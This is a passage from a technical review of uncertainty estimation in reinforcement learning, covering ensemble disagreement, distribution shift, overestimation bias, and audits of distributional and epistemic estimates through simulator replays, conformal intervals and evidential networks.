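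In the standard data set of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so the weights attached to them never affect the training loss. The exact posterior for such a weight is therefore its prior, and each weight sample includes a random draw from it. When noise brightens a corner pixel, these random weights change the next layer's inputs. Their effects don't average out, because a ReLU unit passes positive values and blocks negative ones. If a weight has a prior standard deviation of 5 and the pixel has a value of 1, a unit whose input would otherwise be 0 outputs about 2 on average. Conventional training avoids this by shrinking the weight to zero, so the pixel has no effect.

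Izmailov and colleagues show that any linear dependency among the inputs leaves some direction in the weights undetermined. Dead pixels are one example, and two sensors that always give the same reading are another. In their tests on images of digits, some Bayesian networks did no better than random guessing on brightened or artificially fogged images, while an ensemble of ten conventional networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

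These experiments measure accuracy rather than the detection of unfamiliar states, for which the same random weights may be useful. With a prior standard deviation of 5 on the pit sensor, predictions from different weight samples would vary widely for the corridor with the pit. Conventional networks all predict 8 because they don't use the sensor, which is harmless if the sensor is faulty but disastrous if there is a pit.

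The proposed remedy is a prior that gives first-layer weights low variance in directions the training data do not cover. It improved accuracy on corrupted images, but it should also reduce the disagreement among sampled networks that could reveal an unfamiliar input. An agent could use a network with this prior to choose actions and a separate set of more varied networks to detect unfamiliar states.

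### Larger networks disagree less

Averages of several networks disagree less than single networks do. If single networks have a standard deviation of 2 around their common mean, averages of 64 independent networks have a standard deviation of only 0.25. Kirsch demonstrates this with ensembles of ensembles. In a toy regression with four data points, he compared ten groups of networks and increased the size of each group from 1 to 64. The disagreement between the groups' averages shrank, even far from the data. He then divided 24 image classifiers into groups of different sizes, and the groups' disagreement became slowly worse at separating familiar from unfamiliar images as the groups got larger.

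He hypothesizes that a large network behaves like an ensemble internally, because each layer averages over many units. Ensembles of large networks would then be ensembles of ensembles. In line with this, the members of ten-network ensembles that classify handwritten digits disagreed less as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. Disagreement also fell on pictures of clothing and house numbers.

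Even so, the wider networks separated digits from clothing slightly better, although the average gap between the two sets of scores had narrowed. A detector depends on the ranking of the scores, which can stay the same when all the scores shrink. But a threshold set for a small network can fail on a larger one. If an unfamiliar state has an epistemic standard deviation of 1.8 in the small network and 0.6 in the larger one, a threshold of 1.0 will flag it in the first but not in the second. Kirsch also cites earlier work by Fellaji and Pennerath in which detection became significantly worse on a harder image data set.

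Kirsch also trained masks that select ten different subsets of the weights in one wide network. The resulting small networks recovered much of the lost disagreement. This result is consistent with hidden ensembles but, as Kirsch acknowledges, does not prove that they cause the decline. The recovered ensemble was still worse at detecting clothing than the wide network's own output.

He connects the decline to a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which all starting weights lead to the same trained function. This holds only if the initial outputs are negligible. Otherwise each network, however wide, keeps part of its random initial function away from the data. Greater width therefore need not eliminate disagreement between networks, which is another reason to add a prior whose scale does not depend on network size.

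Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured the trend in much larger models, using 72 comparisons between public language models and 35 settings of their own smaller ones. Disagreement fell with the number of parameters $N$ roughly as $N^{-\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ between about 0.08 and 0.20, so making the models ten times as large leaves 63% to 83% of the disagreement. The part of the reducible error that disagreement misses fell faster. In one model family, its exponent was 0.240, compared with 0.162 for the part that disagreement captures. At those rates, if disagreement captured 20% of the reducible error at one size, it would capture about 23% at ten times that size.

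On this evidence, the lower disagreement in larger models is partly justified, because larger models make smaller errors. How much of the drop is justified remains uncertain, since the answer depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle. Disagreement was higher on specialized material such as chess games and chemical formulas, but it still fell as models grew. However, language models train on fixed text, and it is unclear whether the same exponents hold for value networks that learn from their own predictions.

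### Familiar states with new rules

Covariate shift changes the inputs but not the correct output for each input. The correct output can also change while the state looks the same, such as when a motor weakens or a reward changes. An uncertainty estimate computed from the state and action by networks with fixed weights will then be the same as before, whatever the prior, architecture or ensemble size.

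After 1,000 pulls and 500 wins on the gambling machine that pays 10 points or nothing, the agent expects 5 points per pull, with an epistemic standard deviation of 0.16. The owner then lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 5%. The true average is now 0.5 points, about 28 epistemic standard deviations below the prediction, but the agent's epistemic standard deviation is still 0.16.

Continued learning does not help much if the agent still assumes the odds are fixed. The table shows its belief after 100 further pulls with five wins, starting from a flat prior.

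| Data the agent uses | Expected payout | Epistemic standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 pulls | 5.0 | 0.16 |
| All 1,100 pulls | 4.6 | 0.15 |
| Last 100 pulls only | 0.6 | 0.23 |

If the agent keeps all its data, it becomes slightly more certain of a value that is wrong by about 4 points. Forgetting old data solves this, but then epistemic uncertainty never falls very low, even if the machine stays the same for years.

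The change shows up in outcomes much sooner than in the estimate. Ten losses in a row have a probability of about 0.1% at the old odds and 60% at the new odds, so a monitor that compares predictions with results could raise an alarm after ten pulls. By then the losses have already happened, the same drawback that Mittag and colleagues found for detectors based on prediction errors. The monitor also needs to observe the outcome. A deployed robot may have no reward signal at all, in which case its data would not show a change in what its users want.

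Changed dynamics are often easier to notice than changed rewards, because they eventually lead to unusual states. A robot with a weak motor lags behind its usual trajectory, and a state-based detector may react once the robot is far enough off. Giving the networks the last few states and actions as input also helps, because an unexpected transition makes the sequence unfamiliar even if the resulting state is familiar.

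### The highest value may be the largest error

Taking the highest of several predicted values favours untried actions that the network overestimates, so offline agents need pessimistic targets. The uncertainty estimate helps less when the networks make the same errors.

The table again considers ten untried actions, each with a true value of 0. Each network's error is the sum of a part that all networks share and a part of its own. The size of the total error is fixed, and the shared part varies. The third column gives the average of the highest value from one network. The last column gives the result for double Q-learning, which picks the action with one network and estimates that action's value with another.

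| Standard deviation of shared error | Disagreement between networks | Highest value | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.06 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 2.06 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Double Q-learning removes the bias only when the errors are independent. In the second row, the networks disagree by only 0.5, so even a penalty of two standard deviations would leave an overestimate of more than 2 points. Choosing the action with the highest penalized value makes the error worse if disagreement varies between actions, because it favours actions on which the networks agree and are wrong, which would make the corridor with the pit an attractive choice.

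Bootstrapping can hide value errors in states the agent has visited often. Clements and colleagues train both of their auxiliary networks on the same targets, so after enough visits both learn the same inflated value and their outputs no longer differ. A detector of unfamiliar states would correctly classify these states as familiar, even though their estimated values are still wrong.

Besides using pessimistic targets, an offline agent can restrict the maximum to actions that appear in its data for similar states. This does not rely on disagreement between value estimates, so it also works against errors they share, but the agent misses any untried action that is better. The agent also needs a rule for judging which states are similar. If it compares learned features, feature collapse can make different states look similar, and the maximum can then include actions never tried in the current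 state or any state like it.

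## Checking the estimates against the environment

Comparing a group of networks with one another cannot reveal an error that they all make, but checking them against the environment can. If the agent learned in a simulator, its designer can reset the simulator to a chosen state, run the agent from there thousands of times, and compare the returns with the predicted distribution. This tests the aleatoric estimate directly. The epistemic estimate is harder to test because it describes the agent's knowledge, and the environment provides no true value to compare it with.

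### Replaying one state many times

The basic test has four steps:

1. Save the simulator's complete internal state at a decision the agent faces.
2. Restore it, take one of the available actions, and follow the agent's policy to the end of the episode.
3. Add up the rewards with the same discount factor and reward scaling as in training.
4. Repeat with new random numbers, and then do the same for the other actions.

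Prasad warns that the last step can go wrong because a saved state usually includes the simulator's random number generator. If every replay starts from the same copy of the generator, they all draw the same numbers and end with the same return. A gamble that gives either 10 points or nothing then appears to have a fixed outcome, and a network that predicts its odds correctly appears to be wrong. Each replay therefore needs a new seed.

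The number of replays should depend on the rarest outcome that matters. If an action returns −1,000 with probability 0.002, 200 replays have a 67% chance of missing that outcome, while 2,000 have only a 2% chance. A saved state also fixes variables that the agent cannot see, so a mismatch may come from hidden information rather than a bad prediction. The test for state aliasing in the first section can distinguish these two causes.

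### Measuring a claimed difference in risk

Prasad's audit of distributional agents is the largest test of this kind so far. It is a single-author preprint from July 2026, and nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication.

The audit covers predictions that could change the choice of a risk-sensitive user. For the agent's top two actions, with returns $Z_1$ and $Z_2$, it computes the excess Wasserstein gap, which is the 1-Wasserstein distance minus the difference in means:

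$$\Delta = W_1(Z_1,Z_2) - \big|\mathbb{E}[Z_1]-\mathbb{E}[Z_2]\big|.$$

Suppose one action always returns 8, and the other returns 0 with probability 0.2 and 10 otherwise. The means are equal and the Wasserstein distance is 3.2, so the excess gap is 3.2. If the certain action returned 11 instead, the distance and the difference in means would both be 3, and the excess gap would be zero. The certain action would then be better at every quantile (first-order stochastic dominance), so nobody who wants more reward would choose the other one, whatever their attitude to risk. A positive excess gap means the choice could depend on that attitude. Prasad treats a gap in the network's predicted distributions as unverified and checks it against the gap in the replayed returns.

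The Wasserstein distance has a noise floor. Two finite samples from the same distribution never match exactly, so the distance between them is positive even when the actions are equally risky. For normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 5, noise alone adds about 0.8 to the distance with 20 replays per action and 0.08 with 2,000.

The audit handles this with two tests. To confirm that a trade-off exists, it repeatedly shuffles the action labels on the returns, recomputes the gap each time, and checks whether the real gap is larger than the shuffled ones. To refute a claim, it resamples the replayed returns and checks whether the predicted gap lies above the range of plausible true gaps. Noise inflates the measured gap, which makes refutation harder and so favours the network. A correction for multiple tests limits the expected share of false findings to 10%. Many claims are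 neither confirmed nor refuted, usually because the gaps they predict are too small.

### Most of the strongest claims were false

Prasad trained 33 agents on three MinAtar games: 15 with QR-DQN, nine with C51 and nine with IQN. He audited 49 states from each run, including 14 from the 2% with the largest predicted gaps. Across the three algorithms, the audit refuted 40–95% of these largest predicted gaps and confirmed almost none. The table shows the results for C51 and IQN.

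| Agent and game | Refuted, largest claims | Refuted, other states | Confirmed | Correlation with true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C51, Breakout | 81% | 10% | 0 of 147 | 0.02 |
| C51, Seaquest | 95% | 16% | 0 of 147 | 0.05 |
| C51, Asterix | 57% | 5% | 0 of 147 | −0.11 |
| IQN, Breakout | 64% | 7% | 0 of 147 | 0.08 |
| IQN, Seaquest | 79% | 7% | 0 of 147 | −0.11 |
| IQN, Asterix | 40% | 8% | 0 of 147 | −0.08 |

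The clearest errors came from Breakout states in which the player had already lost the ball. All 2,000 replays gave the same return, yet the network predicted risks for the two actions that differed by up to 0.44. Such states accounted for 14 of the 70 largest differences QR-DQN predicted in that game.

A test that never confirms anything could be too weak, so Prasad also ran it on RiskyGrid, a small environment with built-in trade-offs. The same audit confirmed 143 of 147 claims there, and the predicted gaps correlated with the true ones at 0.92. It still confirmed at least 96% of the claims in a version with much weaker trade-offs.

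The control also changes how to read the MinAtar results. If the audit can detect faint trade-offs but finds none in hundreds of MinAtar states, those states probably contain hardly any. Even a perfect network would then have no trade-offs to identify, and a correlation near zero is unsurprising when the true gap barely varies. The audit is therefore strong evidence that these networks predict differences in risk where none exist, but much weaker evidence that they miss real differences, which they did detect on RiskyGrid.

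The largest claims had a high refutation rate for a similar reason. Picking the largest of many noisy predictions selects the largest errors, which are the easiest to refute. Prasad got a similar pattern of refutations when he reassigned the same claims to states without regard to the truth. These errors are still a problem for a risk-sensitive agent, because large predicted differences are what change its choices.

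The audit also provides little information about the total variance of a return. Two actions in a busy game may share nearly all their randomness, and a network could predict this shared spread well but get the small difference between the actions wrong.

Prasad extended the test to full Atari games with two publicly available QR-DQN agents. The audit refuted all 14 of the largest claims in Breakout but only two of 14 in Seaquest, where the predicted gaps were about the size of the noise floor. The audit used sticky actions, a setting that makes the game randomly repeat the previous action, but the agents had trained without them. Prasad therefore does not count this as an independent replication.

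### Does the predicted CVaR help anyone choose?

A risk measure can be useful even if the distribution behind it is inaccurate, as long as the measure ranks the actions correctly. Prasad compared choosing actions by predicted CVaR with choosing them by predicted mean, in states with large predicted gaps where the replays showed a clear difference in the actions' true CVaR. In the table, CVaR is the mean of the worst tenth of returns, and the loss is how far the chosen action's true CVaR falls below the best action's, on average.

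| Agent and game | States | Safer choice, by CVaR | Safer choice, by mean | Loss, by CVaR | Loss, by mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QR-DQN, Breakout | 27 | 81% | 44% | 0.20 | 1.36 |
| QR-DQN, Seaquest | 35 | 34% | 63% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| QR-DQN, Asterix | 27 | 52% | 48% | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| C51, Breakout | 17 | 65% | 71% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| C51, Seaquest | 18 | 28% | 56% | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| C51, Asterix | 14 | 36% | 57% | 0.48 | 0.24 |

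For QR-DQN, CVaR was good at identifying the safer action in Breakout, useless in Asterix and misleading in Seaquest. The samples are small, and with three algorithms, three games and two risk levels, some results would look significant by chance. The Seaquest result is probably not one of them, because QR-DQN chose the safer action only 24% of the time for the worst quarter of returns, which would happen by chance in about one of 1,250 tests.

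Actions differ in CVaR even though the audit found no trade-offs, probably because one action is worse throughout, including in its bad outcomes. An agent with accurate means would then choose the safer action without modelling risk. Choosing by predicted mean gave the safer action only 44% of the time in Breakout, so part of CVaR's advantage there may come from poor estimates of the mean.

### Training longer, averaging and rescaling

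The false gaps persisted throughout training. For QR-DQN in Breakout, the audit refuted 81% of the largest predicted gaps after 500,000 steps and 83% after 3 million, although the score rose from 8.6 to 14.4. Across all 33 runs, better agents did not predict fewer false gaps. The predictions also differed between agents trained on the same game from different seeds. At a state where one agent predicted a large gap, the others typically reproduced only 4% of it. Prasad concludes that the false gaps come from the learning process, with its changing policy and bootstrapped targets.

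If the errors differ between seeds, averaging several networks should remove much of the error. Averaging five QR-DQN networks reduced the refutation rate for the largest claims from 95% to 81% in Breakout and from 95% to 57% in Asterix, but the rate hardly changed in Seaquest (100% to 98%). The audit also confirmed eight claims in Breakout. The five networks shared one replay buffer, so they may have had some of the same errors. Even if the errors were independent, averaging five of them would leave a fifth of their variance, whereas the covariance that Clements and colleagues use would cancel it on average. Nobody seems to have audited the covariance estimator in this way.

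Training QR-DQN to maximize the mean of its worst quarter of returns did not help. The agents played well, but the audit refuted 88–98% of the largest claims and confirmed none.

Prasad also tried recalibration, which replaces each predicted gap with the typical true gap for predictions of that size. On the controls, none of the recalibrated claims were refuted, and the predictions still identified 98–99% of the real trade-offs. On MinAtar, recalibration shrank the largest claims to 12–22% of their original size and left no useful ones. He takes this as evidence that the predictions contain no information about true risk, but predicting almost no trade-offs would be correct if MinAtar has almost none. The experiment does show that the original predicted gaps were far too large. A game with known trade-offs and more complicated dynamics would better test whether the predictions lack information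 about risk.

A user cannot easily spot the false claims without a simulator. A classifier given 13 features of the predicted distributions identified unsupported claims no better than the size of the gap did.

### Does disagreement fall with data?

The audit covers only predicted return distributions, so epistemic estimates need separate tests. The simplest is to add data and check whether disagreement falls, which is the first requirement Charpentier and colleagues set. They tracked disagreement during ordinary training and wrote that they knew of no explicit evidence that ensemble disagreement shrinks as data is added. But the policy, the visited states and the size of the Q-values also change during training.

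A cleaner version is to fix the policy and a set of test states, then train new ensembles from scratch on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 transitions. If the observations are independent and cover everything that affects the return, the epistemic variance should fall about tenfold with each tenfold increase in data. Dropout with a fixed rate would fail this test because its variance levels off.

The test also needs a case in which disagreement should stay high. In the corridor from the section on carrying uncertainty back through time, the designer can remove from the training data every transition in which the agent opens the door. The value of the first state should then stay uncertain no matter how many times the agent walks down the corridor. An ensemble with a shared target would pass the first half of the test but fail this half.

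### Does disagreement predict the error?

An estimate can fall with data and still be ten times too small. To check its size, compare the networks' average prediction $\bar Q$ with $\hat G$, the average of $n$ replayed returns. If the true Q-value behaves like one more independent draw from the distribution that produced the $K$ networks, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat G-\bar Q)^2\big] = \Big(1+\frac{1}{K}\Big)V_{\text{mean}} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n},$$

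where $V_{\text{mean}}$ is the unbiased variance of the networks' means and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the return. The last term is the noise in the replays.

Suppose ten networks have an epistemic variance of about 0.25 in a group of states where returns have a standard deviation of 5. With 2,000 replays per state, the squared difference between the networks' mean prediction and the average replayed return should average about 0.29. If it averages 1.11 instead, the epistemic variance should be four times as large. With only 20 replays per state, noise in the returns would add 1.25 to the squared difference and make the problem hard to detect.

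Diaz-Bone and colleagues measured how well DEVOTE's estimate correlates with error. This correlation shows whether the estimate ranks states correctly, but not whether its size is right. Exploration bonuses and alarm thresholds both depend on the size. Errors in neighbouring states are often similar, so a comparison of the estimate's size with the actual error should cover several training runs, and it should include states the agent rarely visits. The robot with an untrained pit sensor would pass this check in every ordinary corridor and fail it by 18 points in the corridor with a pit.

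### Do the two estimates move independently?

An agent can estimate total uncertainty well but split it badly into aleatoric and epistemic parts. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this split on image classifiers, using 19 methods. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, which allows the standard entropy split. On ImageNet, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates from each of these twelve ranked the images similarly, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99.

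Even perfect estimates of the two uncertainties will be somewhat correlated, because noisy data take longer to learn from. The table gives the correct variances for estimating an average reward with known noise and a flat prior.

| Noise variance | Observations | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100 | 25 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 400 | 25 | 0.0625 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 100 | 400 | 100 | 0.25 |

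The correct epistemic and aleatoric values have a rank correlation of 0.71 across these four cases. Comparing particular pairs of cases is a more informative test. Only the epistemic estimate should change between the first two rows. The aleatoric estimate should quadruple between the first and last rows, while the epistemic estimate stays the same. A designer with a simulator can run this test on an agent by adding known noise to the rewards and varying the number of transitions.

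Mucsányi and colleagues recognize the problem and put the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet at no more than 0.45. They got this figure by comparing disagreement among human labellers, as a measure of true aleatoric uncertainty, with the models' epistemic estimates. Errors in those estimates would lower the correlation, so the true limit may be higher, but it would have to be much higher to explain correlations close to 1.

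One pair did have a rank correlation of only 0.15. Its aleatoric estimate came from an ordinary classifier, and its epistemic estimate came from the Mahalanobis method, which measures the distance between an image's features and those of the training data. This method was also the best at detecting corrupted images, but it had trained on the same corruptions at the same strength, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger. A low correlation alone does not show that the two kinds of uncertainty have been separated, because a random number would also be uncorrelated with the aleatoric estimate.

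These results show that splitting total uncertainty by a formula does not guarantee separate measurements of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. They concern classifiers and entropy, so they do not show that the variance split fails for returns.

### Testing joint predictions

Most tests score one prediction at a time, which cannot separate the two uncertainties. *The Neural Testbed* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) explains why with a variant of the first section's two coins. One coin is fair, and the other always lands on the same side, but nobody knows which side. For a single flip, the predicted probability of heads is 0.5 for either coin. For two flips, each of the four sequences has a probability of 0.25 with the fair coin, while the other coin gives two heads or two tails, each with a probability of 0.5. A joint prediction, which covers several outcomes together, therefore shows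 what the learner expects to find out.

The difference grows with the number of flips. If the second coin lands heads ten times in a row, a learner that modeled it as fair incurs a logarithmic loss of 6.9, against 0.7 for one that modeled it as always landing the same way. Similarly, if two returns are independent given the weights, their covariance across weight samples equals $V_{\text{mean}}$.

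Osband and colleagues generated classification problems from random neural networks. They scored predictions of one label and joint predictions of ten labels, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Error, one label | Error, ten labels |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
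| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

An ordinary ensemble was hardly better than a single network on either score, but adding random priors cut the error on ten labels by a quarter. Each method except Langevin sampling, which was too slow, was then used to choose among 1,000 actions by Thompson sampling. Methods with better joint predictions lost less reward, but scores on single labels were not significantly related to the loss. *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning* (2022) found the same contrast on real data sets, where tuned methods scored about equally on single predictions but very differently on joint ones.

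*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a problem in which all but one of the available actions pay 1 or 0 with equal, known probability. The remaining action always pays the same amount, either 1 or 0, but the agent does not know which until it tries that action once. An agent that uses only single predictions cannot distinguish this action from the others, so its expected loss grows with the number of actions, while that of exact Thompson sampling stays bounded. The paper also reports that methods with better joint predictions made better decisions in the bsuite reinforcement learning tasks.

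To apply this to a trained agent with Gaussian heads or C51, a designer can replay one state and action ten times. For each network, the designer multiplies the probabilities it gave to the ten returns, then averages these products over the networks. Averaging the networks before multiplying would discard the correlation the test is meant to measure. The designer needs to compute the score over many states or environments, because a confident network can be right once by luck.

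### What a conformal interval guarantees

Conformal prediction uses a model's errors on a calibration set, which the model did not train on, to correct its intervals. It makes the intervals wide enough to have covered most of those errors. With 99 calibration errors, the 90th smallest gives a 90% interval. If the next case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any rank among them, so the interval covers it with probability at least 90%. This holds however bad the model is, though a bad model will have wide intervals.

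Reinforcement learning data do not fit these conditions well, since consecutive states are related and recordings often stop before the return is complete. Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, address both problems. They add $k$ recorded rewards to a return sampled from the learned distribution for the state reached after $k$ steps. They then draw calibration cases at random, with weights that make them resemble the states of interest. For a target coverage of $1-\alpha$, they prove that with enough calibration data the true coverage is at least

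$$1-\alpha-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|\hat w-w|-\sqrt{2L\gamma^k\,\mathbb{E}[\bar W_1]},$$

where $\hat w$ and $w$ are the estimated and correct weights, $L$ is the highest density of any return distribution, and $\bar W_1$ is the learned distribution's largest 1-Wasserstein error over all states.

The guarantee therefore depends on the error that the method is supposed to correct. Suppose the weights are exact, $L$ is 0.08 (as for normal returns with a standard deviation of 5) and the Wasserstein error is 0.5. For a 90% interval with $\gamma=0.8$, the guaranteed coverage is 65% with one recorded reward and 74% with five. With $\gamma=0.99$, it is only 62% with five. These are worst cases, and in two small test problems with $\gamma=0.8$, coverage was close to 90%. Intervals taken directly from the learned quantiles covered too few returns in the same problems. With a simulator, complete replays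 can replace the sampled part, which removes the last term from the formula.

Even exact coverage is only an average over states. If returns are certain in nine states out of ten and vary widely in the tenth, an interval of almost no width can reach 90% coverage while missing nearly every return from the tenth state. Gan and colleagues use the absolute error as their score, which gives every state an interval of the same width. The interval also combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, so an agent cannot use it to decide where to explore.

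### Evidential networks and virtual observations

Evidential networks estimate both uncertainties in one pass. CEQR-DQN, the agent that Rajakrishnan and colleagues compared with UA-DQN, comes from Stutts, Erricolo and colleagues (2024), in *Echoes of Socratic Doubt*. It builds on a network that outputs a predicted mean and three positive numbers $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which describe a belief about the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The standard formulas are

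$$\text{aleatoric} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha-1}, \qquad \text{epistemic} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha-1)}.$$

The number $\nu$ acts as a count of virtual observations, but the main training loss does not tie it to the number of real ones. That loss scores one target at a time and depends on $\beta$ and $\nu$ only through $\beta(1+\nu)/\nu$. With $\alpha=3$, the settings $\beta=50$, $\nu=4$ and $\beta=60$, $\nu=24$ fit every target equally well. The epistemic variance is 6.25 under the first and 1.25 under the second, while the total is 31.25 under both. As in the two-coin problem, single predictions do not determine how the total divides into epistemic and aleatoric variance.

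The epistemic estimate depends on an extra penalty that discourages high confidence where errors are large. In a noisy state, errors stay large however often the agent visits, so the penalty can make noise in a familiar state look like epistemic uncertainty.

CEQR-DQN adds a calibration loss, inspired by conformal prediction, meant to produce intervals that cover 90% of the targets. Stutts and colleagues caution that the coverage guarantee may not hold in reinforcement learning, because it assumes that new data resemble the data used for calibration. The targets are also bootstrapped, so an interval can cover 90% of them and still miss the real returns if the network's prediction for the next state is wrong. The experiments measured game scores but did not compare the predicted intervals with replayed returns. Stutts and colleagues turned off sticky actions, partly because the actions interfered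 with calibration. Prasad did not audit these two methods, but he notes that calibrated methods like them may behave differently from the agents he tested.
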